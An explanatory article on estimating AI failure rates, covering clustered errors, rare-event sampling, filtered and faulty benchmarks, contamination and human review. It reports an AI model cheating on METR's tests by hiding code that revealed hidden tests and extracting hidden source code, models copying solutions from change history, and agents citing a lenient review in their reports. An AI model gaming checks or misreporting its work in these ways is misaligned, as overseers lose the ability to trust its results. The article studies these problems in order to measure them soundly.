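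Real benchmarks vary widely in how much clustering matters. Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three of them. The last two columns convert the ratios into approximate correlations and effective sample sizes:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
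| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 2,900 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 | 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides about a third as much information, because many of its questions share a passage.

Researchers with the individual answers do not have to assume a correlation. The formula that Miller recommends adds a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

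clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1 / n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two answers from one cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below, so scores that rise and fall together widen the interval. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a statistical model with a separate difficulty level for each cluster gives the same correction if the correlation is equal in every cluster. If the correlation differs between clusters, Miller's formula still works, but the statistical model uses a pooled value.

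The clustered formula needs many clusters, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. With fewer, its intervals tend to be too narrow. Humanity's First Exam has 136 clusters, but if a model's errors come from only ten of them, the estimate still depends heavily on which ten the researchers happened to write. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that let each cluster have its own success rate was accurate for small clustered tests.

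### When to add runs and when to add items

More runs per item reduce the uncertainty caused by random variation between runs, while more items also reduce the uncertainty caused by the choice of items. With n independent items and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

where V_items is the variance of the failure rates of individual items and V_runs is the average variance between runs of one item. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In an example from Miller, items have every success rate from 0% to 100% equally often, so V_items is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. A second run of each item cuts the total variance by a third, four runs cut it by half and six by 56%, but even unlimited runs cannot cut it by more than two thirds.

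For a fixed number of answers, asking new questions is always better than repeating old ones. If the correlation were 0.6 throughout Humanity's First Exam, doubling the runs from six to 12 would raise the effective sample size only from 221 to 224, while doubling the number of families would raise it to 441.

Writing and checking an item usually costs more than running a model on it, though, which makes some repetition worthwhile. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest at

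K = √((cost of an item / cost of a run) × (V_runs / V_items))

In Miller's example, V_runs is twice V_items, so if a new item costs as much as 50 runs, the best choice is √(50 × 2) = 10 runs per item. If failures are more systematic, so that V_runs is half of V_items, the best choice is √(50 × 0.5) = 5 runs. Researchers also need repeated runs to estimate pass^k.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to remove the variation between runs, because it can change the failure rate. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to one. When its answers are sampled with these probabilities, it fails 33% of the time on average. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it fails only the 25% of questions where its probability of being correct is below one half.

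A forecaster comparing two models should test both on the same items and analyse the difference on each one. Differences in difficulty then partly cancel out. Suppose two models' scores on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. By Miller's formulas, analysing the differences then halves the variance of the comparison. Even so, a benchmark needs about 730 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. (Miller gives a reduction of a third and 969 questions because of an arithmetic slip.)

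### Why rare failures take millions of trials

A much larger benchmark is still too small if failures are very rare. When p is small, the standard error is close to √(p / n), so reaching a standard error of ε takes about p / ε² trials. For a failure rate of one in 100,000 and a standard error of 10% of that rate, this comes to

n = 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷

or ten million trials. These would produce about 100 failures, and the relative error is always roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. Almost all of the ten million trials are successes that add little information.

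Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for a way to observe more failures in the same number of trials. ("Five nines" means 99.999% reliability.) They used nine arithmetic templates in the style of GSM-Symbolic, each with about 100,000 possible problems, and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort. Each model solved each problem several times, usually up to 16 or 24, and its answer was decided by majority vote, with a tie counted as a failure.

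The failures were highly concentrated on particular numbers. In one template, the task is to find how many of a juggler's balls are blue golf balls. About 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case, the model correctly worked out that 84 of 168 balls were golf balls, then calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On another template, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On a third, 86% of Qwen's failures came when a recipe used a ratio with one cup of water, because the model unnecessarily converted cups to teaspoons.

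### Finding failures without biasing the estimate

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for estimating rare events, to find such inputs automatically:

1. Draw problems at random, with every value of every parameter equally likely.
2. Run the model on them and keep the problems it fails.
3. Make the parameter values in the failed problems somewhat more likely, and draw again.
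4. Repeat this ten times, then mix the resulting distribution with the original one so that every problem keeps some chance of selection.

The share of failures among problems drawn from the new distribution far overestimates the true failure rate. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each failure by P / Q, where P is the problem's probability under the original distribution and Q is its probability under the new one. A failure on a problem that the new distribution makes 25 times more likely counts as 1/25 of a failure.

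For example, imagine that 2% of problems contain a troublesome fraction and fail 4% of the time, while the others fail 0.02% of the time. The true failure rate is 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.02% = 0.0996%, and the troublesome fraction accounts for 80% of it. A researcher draws 10,000 problems, half of them with the troublesome fraction:

| Problems | Draws | Expected failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
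|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the troublesome fraction | 5,000 | 200 | 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 | 8.00 |
| Without it | 5,000 | 1 | 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96 | 1.96 |

The weighted total is 9.96, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.0996%, the true rate. The estimate is about as precise as one from 24,000 ordinary draws. The gain is modest, despite the 201 failures, because a fifth of the estimate comes from a single scattered failure with a large weight. Importance sampling helps much more when nearly all failures share a cause.

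The measured savings fit this account. Most exceeded a factor of two, and the largest was a factor of 156, for Gemini on the template with the number 35. That saving depended on majority voting with 16 votes per problem, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic failures. With eight votes, the saving on the same template was less than fourfold. On a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out, the method saved almost nothing.

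Kim and colleagues could then distinguish models that would look equally perfect on a normal benchmark. On a template about the length of fish, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time, Gemini 0.0328% and Qwen 0.0614%. Each would be expected to make less than one error on a benchmark of 1,000 such questions. These rates are for the majority vote of 16 runs, so they are not comparable with one minus pass@1.

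### Limits of the method

The method depends on a program that can generate problems from a list of parameters and calculate the right answers. Such a program is easy to write for school arithmetic but not for most work that people give to AI systems. Errors in the answer key would also matter far more than usual, since even one wrong answer per 1,000 problems would outnumber the real failures. The results cover three small models, and nobody knows whether failures of frontier models on harder tasks are as concentrated. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study, which may include the most reliable ones.

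The search can miss failures. It learns a separate distribution for each parameter, so it is less efficient when a failure requires two particular values together. If it misses a kind of failure, the estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct. But most repetitions would give estimates that are too low, and a few would give estimates that are much too high because a missed failure turned up with a large weight.

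To save computation, the researchers stored between 16 and 40 answers to each problem and drew from these at random instead of running the model again each time. Their intervals therefore leave out some uncertainty about the model's real failure rate. This matters most for the templates on which they found no failures in a million draws. For these they report a 99% upper bound of 5.3 in a million, which agrees with the exact binomial formula. The rule of three would give a 95% bound of three in a million. The binomial formula assumes independent trials, but draws from stored answers are not independent.

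### From test samples to large-scale use

Even a rare failure will happen many times if enough people use a system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, so a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 expected failures in a billion queries. This estimate is only as accurate as the failure rate, which depends on how failure is defined. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that users may regularly encounter behaviour that developers never saw in testing.

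Most research on this problem concerns harmful outputs rather than wrong answers, but the statistics are similar. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a bad answer to each prompt in a small test, then predicts the highest such probability among many more prompts.

The prediction uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. If p is the probability of a bad answer to one prompt, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score

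ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, this score should rise by the same amount every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase multiplies log p by a constant. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in a million runs, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast continues as follows:

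| Prompts | Exponent | Failure rate of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use such a forecast to distinguish a failure rate of one in a hundred queries from one in a million.

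In most of these tests, the researchers read the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model. This takes little compute, but it does not work for a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. Estimating the probability of a wrong answer would then require running every prompt many times. Jones and colleagues also ran each prompt repeatedly in a smaller experiment, with 10,000 prompts and at least 100 runs of each.

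### Checking the estimators

Methods for estimating the probability of very rare events are hard to check, because checking them requires enough trials to count those events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoided this problem by using models small enough to run billions of times. It used existing reference probabilities, obtained by running models with one, two and four layers on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token, for tokens chosen between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs.

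Two importance-sampling methods often found no inputs that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated the probability as zero. A third method, which recombines parts of the model's internal calculations, never gave an estimate of zero but overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten probability. Their method was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which method scored best depended on whether the scoring rule penalized underestimates more than overestimates. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

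Even the reference probabilities were uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative error of 48%. The models were tiny and the inputs were random tokens, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to frontier models and real questions.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests larger models over shorter extrapolations, comparing the extrapolated failure rates with direct counts. One of those counts was eight failures in 100,000 runs, which by itself is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 16 in 100,000. The paper's error bands widen as the extrapolation gets longer, but they don't account for the possibility that the trend bends.

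*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the risk on the other 70%, with good results. The set contains 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. If the random split separated paraphrases of the same question, as seems likely, nearly every question in the second group also appeared in the first group in different words. The test would then be weak evidence about new questions. It is also limited because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

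*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples from the original model, so it doesn't have to learn a new distribution. The method periodically shifts sampling effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than those from ordinary sampling.

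None of these techniques corrects for differences between the test questions and the questions users ask. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study what happens when the source changes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the probabilities varied substantially with the mix of prompts. A company that wants to extrapolate a failure rate to a million customers therefore needs a random sample of those customers' questions, and a new sample when the questions change.

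## When a benchmark score misstates the failure rate

A confidence interval accounts only for random error, such as which questions happened to be sampled. If a benchmark's questions are unusually hard or its answer key contains errors, running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. Some of these problems make models look worse than they are and others make them look better, and they may not cancel out.

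### Questions chosen because models failed them

Humanity's First Exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They ran each candidate question four times on each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

An imaginary set of 10,000 candidates shows how much this can matter. Suppose that all five models fail a given question equally often, with probability f per run. The question then survives the filter with probability 1 − (1 − f)^20:

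| Failure rate per run | Candidates | Chance of surviving | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 2% | 178 |
| 1% | 900 | 18% | 164 |
| 10% | 100 | 88% | 88 |

The models fail 0.28% of the time on all the candidate questions but 2.5% of the time on the 430 that remain, nearly nine times as often. Only the lower rate indicates how often they fail on ordinary easy questions.

Because of regression to the mean, the filter can also make later models look better when nothing has improved. During the 20 selection runs, the models fail 6.5% of the time on the 430 questions. If the designers ran the same models again, or tested a later model of the same ability, the rate would drop to 2.5%, because many of the questions passed the filter only through one chance failure.

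Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a stricter filter. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models and could submit only those that the models failed or, for multiple-choice questions, those on which the models did worse on average than random guessing. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers then chose the best. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the final questions correctly and OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0%. The paper calls these low scores "partially by design". Fewer than one in five of the contributors' attempts had produced a question that the models failed, although some attempts were probably rewordings of earlier questions.

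A new model can score higher on such an exam simply because its weaknesses differ from those of the models in the filter. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 600 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and 500 of these are the same questions. Discarding the questions the old model got right leaves 400, of which the new model answers 100 correctly. The new model scores 25% and the old one 0%, although they did equally well on the full set. GPT-5, released after the exam, scored 25.3% on it. Some of its gain over the models in the filter is surely real, but we can't tell how much from the score alone. The paper also warns that small changes near zero are poor evidence of progress.

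The simplest remedy is to draw questions from the work the forecast is about, before any model has seen them, and to keep the ones that models get right. Designers who want a hard exam can save a random sample of the discarded questions and test models on those as well. In the imaginary example, models fail 0.18% of the discarded questions and 2.5% of the kept ones. Weighting these rates by the 9,570 discarded questions and 430 kept ones gives the true failure rate of 0.28%.

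### Faulty questions and tests

A wrong answer key usually makes the failure rate look too high, because a model that gives the right answer gets no credit. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Epoch corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, all the scores rose but the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version was therefore still useful for comparing models, even though it misstated how often each one failed.

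Software benchmarks have a similar problem with their tests. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features, in 12 Python projects. The model receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, or change to the code. Hidden tests then check the patch. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of these 500 were flawed.

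In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after an audit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- **49 tasks had tests that demanded a particular implementation.** In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. A correct patch that used any other name would fail.
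- **26 tasks had tests for features outside the description.** One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- **Seven tasks had other problems.**

The best score at the time was 80.9%, an apparent failure rate of 19%. If the model with that score failed all 82 flawed tasks, it solved about 404 of the other 418, so its failure rate on those was about 3%.

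An audit of only the tasks that a model fails is good at finding tests that are too strict but will miss many that are too lenient. Its corrections can only lower the failure rate, which biases the result. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of the passes too.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two separate reviews of 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and a team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

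Some of these tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. The best model passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 sound ones would remain, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have submitted incomplete fixes, guessed what the tests required or seen the solutions. Removing 30% of the tasks from the total would therefore not give its true failure rate.

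### Correcting for marking errors

A forecaster who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can correct the failure rate. Let f be the true failure rate, a the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The share of all answers marked wrong is

q = (1 − f)·a + f·(1 − b)

and solving for f gives

f = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

For example, suppose a grader rejects 4% of all answers, rejects 3% of correct answers, and never accepts a wrong one. The true failure rate is then (0.04 − 0.03) / 0.97, or about 1%. Among 10,000 answers, about 103 are wrong, and the grader rejects all of them. It also rejects 3% of the 9,897 correct answers, or about 297, so about three quarters of the 400 recorded failures are the grader's mistakes.

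The result is very sensitive to a when failures are rare:

| Correct answers marked wrong (a) | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 1.0% |
| 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 0% |

Suppose an expert checked 300 correct answers and found that the grader had rejected nine. The estimate of a would be 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%, so the true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 2.5%. Accepting wrong answers matters much less here, because a good model gives few of them. Even if the grader accepted 20% of the wrong answers, the estimated failure rate would rise only from 1.0% to 1.3%.

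The formula also assumes that a is the same for every model. This is reasonable for an answer key with random misprints, but less so for tests that require a specific function name, which one model may guess more often than another. It's usually better to repair or remove faulty items, as Epoch did, and to use the formula only when nobody can check every item.

### Answers that models have seen before

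Contamination makes the failure rate look too low, because a model may remember an answer that it could not have worked out. To check SWE-bench Verified for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a fix to a username rule, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

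GPT-5 had been given the solutions, so it might have revealed them by accident. OpenAI used another AI model to check for this and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

Better evidence of an effect on scores comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. In one, which involved Django, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was not specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django had probably added this setting around version 4.1.

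Memorised solutions like these can invalidate a correction for faulty tests. The earlier calculation assumed that the model with the record score of 80.9% failed all 82 flawed tasks. If it solved 31 of them from memory, it solved about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, and its failure rate on those was about 11% rather than 3%.

Models with tools can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the code's change history. New questions do not prevent this if models can still access the answers. Developers have to delete later changes from the history, block the relevant websites and check what the model did.

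The usual way to address training contamination is to compare a model's scores on old and fresh questions. The fresh questions may be harder, so the comparison also needs an older model whose training ended before either set existed. Suppose the older model solves 40% of both sets, which suggests that they are equally difficult. If a newer model solves 80% of the old questions and 65% of the fresh ones, contamination is a likely explanation for the 15-point difference. The older model should not fail nearly every question, because its scores would then be a poor measure of difficulty.

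Private questions help only if they stay private. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for detecting models that do suspiciously well on the public one, and Humanity's First Exam has published only about 20% of its prompts. FrontierMath's questions are mostly private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to part of it. That access makes FrontierMath scores weaker evidence about OpenAI's models than about other developers' models, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the questions. Unsolved problems offer the best protection because there is no solution to remember, but failing to solve one is little evidence of how a model will do on ordinary work.

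### Deciding what counts as a success

The same runs can give very different failure rates under different scoring rules. The clearest example is METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

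METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the model's time horizon under two other rules. The second column below shows what each rule does to an imaginary set of 100 runs with 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 cases of cheating:

| Cheating counts as | Failure rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
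| Neither (runs left out) | 37.5% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 30% | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

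How to score runs in which the model cheated depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A company that needs the work done as instructed should count cheating as failure. That may understate the model's ability, though, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability to do real work, which rarely comes with hidden tests to exploit. Leaving the runs out can mislead just as much, because if a model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, the runs left out are mostly failures.

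METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the harness can change how often a model cheats. The best remedy is therefore to fix the bugs and rerun the affected tasks. Until then, evaluators should choose the main rule in advance and also publish the results under the other rules. They should do the same for other test conditions that can change a score, such as the harness. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

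### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even a sound test that nobody cheats on may check only part of the job. The maintainers of a software project, who decide which changes to accept, or merge, into the code, look at a patch's documentation, its style and whether others can maintain it, as well as whether it works. Benchmarks that only run tests can therefore understate the failure rate.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff examined 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing patches, whereas the original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete the tasks.

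In a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know which patches came from AI.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human patches, to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. This is the same correction for marking errors as before, with a equal to 32% and b equal to zero, and it assumes that all the human patches deserved to pass. Because there were only 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted score could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%, even if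 the 34% were exact. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

After the adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the tests, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the problem at all. Using the maintainers' standard instead of the tests also reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks from about 50 minutes to eight.

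METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their patches after a review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was from September 2025. The evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores was weak, because the difference shrank and was no longer significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

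METR also checked whether the tests reject correct patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one issue. The gap between this result and OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is too large to be chance, but OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR used a small, non-random set of patches from three projects. A patch can also be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the tests reject correct patches across the whole benchmark.

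Forecasters can combine test results on all tasks with expert reviews of a sample. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and experts accept half of a random sample of the passing patches, its success rate on the actual job is about 30%. Experts should also review a sample of the patches that failed the tests, in case some were good. The acceptance rate needs to be measured again for every new model, since a model can improve its style without passing more tests.

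### AI-written research

The gap between passing tests and doing the job may be wider for research, where much of the work is deciding what to test. AI agents have beaten experts at research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small language model train faster. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions instead. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not have seen the findings. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

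One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers. But they dropped promising ideas after small tests, often on artificial data. One agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data and, when those failed, concluded that no method could work. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a simple program could have checked.

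AI reviewers rated the papers more favorably than the researchers did. The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft, but it mostly returned "weak reject" where the researchers saw no case for publication. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Human peer review can also mislead if developers submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. This makes the failure rate look too low, the opposite of the bias from choosing questions that models fail.

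The grading also had weaknesses. The researchers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They did not grade any human papers alongside these, which would have shown how strict they were. Some of the study's lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, and the agents' files for the paper that has since become public, so that others can judge.

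The sample is far too small to estimate a failure rate. Experts graded papers from only two of the study's five runs. Two others were pilots that nobody sent to the original researchers, and the fifth repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made similar mistakes. If each paper had an independent chance p of success, two rejections would rule out only values of p above 78% at the 95% confidence level. A better estimate would need dozens of unpublished questions and graders who review human and AI papers without knowing which is which.

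## Whether a surprising failure shows a lasting limit

Even an accurate failure rate describes only the models tested, but forecasters need to know whether later models will fail in the same way. In April 2025, Kaj Sotala argued in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* that some failures reveal a lasting limit. He concluded that, without further breakthroughs, language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle new problems as broadly as people can.

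### Sotala's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Language models fail some tasks that their other abilities should make easy.
2. Developers could easily train models to do these tasks, so the tasks are not too hard for them. The models fail because what they learned elsewhere has not carried over.
3. An AGI would have to cope with situations that nobody had trained it for.
4. Current methods therefore need at least one breakthrough before they can produce AGI.

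Most of Sotala's cases came from his own use of chatbots. In one, he described a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three empty squares, and asked for the fewest moves that would produce a target arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had double-checked its solution, but its seventh move pushed a piece called Snake into an occupied square. In its diagrams, Snake and another piece alternately disappeared. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid.

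GPT-4.5 also gave 30 as the number of moves the puzzle needed, but the right answer is 15. The six pieces start 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, so any solution takes at least 15 moves, and an online solver found one with exactly 15. When Sotala began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found the answer. He considers it a common failure that a model can describe the right method but does not use it without a hint.

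In another case, a user repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same fork, a move that creates two threats at once. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly. Somani (2024) had already won every game against GPT-4o and Claude Opus, although both models understood the aim of the game.

A third case came from fiction that Sotala was writing with Claude. A character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket. Later in the scene, Claude had her touch the object in her pocket, as if she were still wearing the jacket.

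These cases show that the failures happened, but not how often. Sotala did not use a fixed set of tasks or a fixed number of runs, and he did not count the easy tasks that the models got right. He and the users he quotes reported these failures because they were surprising.

### Retests of the puzzles

Readers soon tried the sliding puzzle on other models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved it by writing a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same kind of search but answered 23 without running it. One reader found that GPT-5 still failed to block the fork in tic-tac-toe, while GPT-5-thinking blocked it and won.

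Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested models without tools, because a search program does not show whether the model itself can keep track of a changing board. They used the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of the 15 puzzle, and drew 50 of its 181,440 solvable boards at random, ten at each of five difficulty levels. The models did not have to find the shortest solution.

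GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the 50 boards (95% interval 19% to 44%) when the prompt included three examples of a systematic search, 22% with ordinary worked examples, and about 8% with only the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board with only the rules and none with either set of examples. Most of its attempts ended in an illegal move.

Schepanowski and Ling then gave the models a list of legal moves at every turn and asked for the best one. No model solved a single puzzle within the limit of 50 moves. They take this as evidence of poor planning, since the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. The setup may also have contributed to the failures, because GPT-5-Thinking had done better when it planned the whole solution at once. In the new setup, it received the current board and its previous move, but apparently not the plan behind that move.

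The weakness therefore lasted at least from the models of early 2025 to GPT-5, on boards that the models were unlikely to have seen. Each model had only one first attempt per board and prompt, so the results cannot show whether it would fail the same board every time. They are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which have improved greatly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

In August 2025, Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, proposed to GPT-5 a version of tic-tac-toe in which the board is turned 90 degrees before the game starts. This changes nothing, because an empty grid looks the same after the turn. According to Futurism, GPT-5's answers became increasingly confused. In the transcript that Mind Matters (2025) published, its answers included the claim that a turn to the right would confuse human players more than a turn to the left. This is a single conversation,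 and Smith's question assumed that some rotations were more confusing than others, but it shows that a model can learn to play a game well and still be easy to mislead about it.

### How strong the evidence is

A failure supports the idea of a lasting limit only if it is more likely when such a limit exists than when it does not. The alternative here is patchy reliability, meaning that models can do tasks of this kind but sometimes fail, and that the failures will become rarer. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

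likelihood ratio = P(failure if the limit is lasting) / P(failure if reliability is patchy)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

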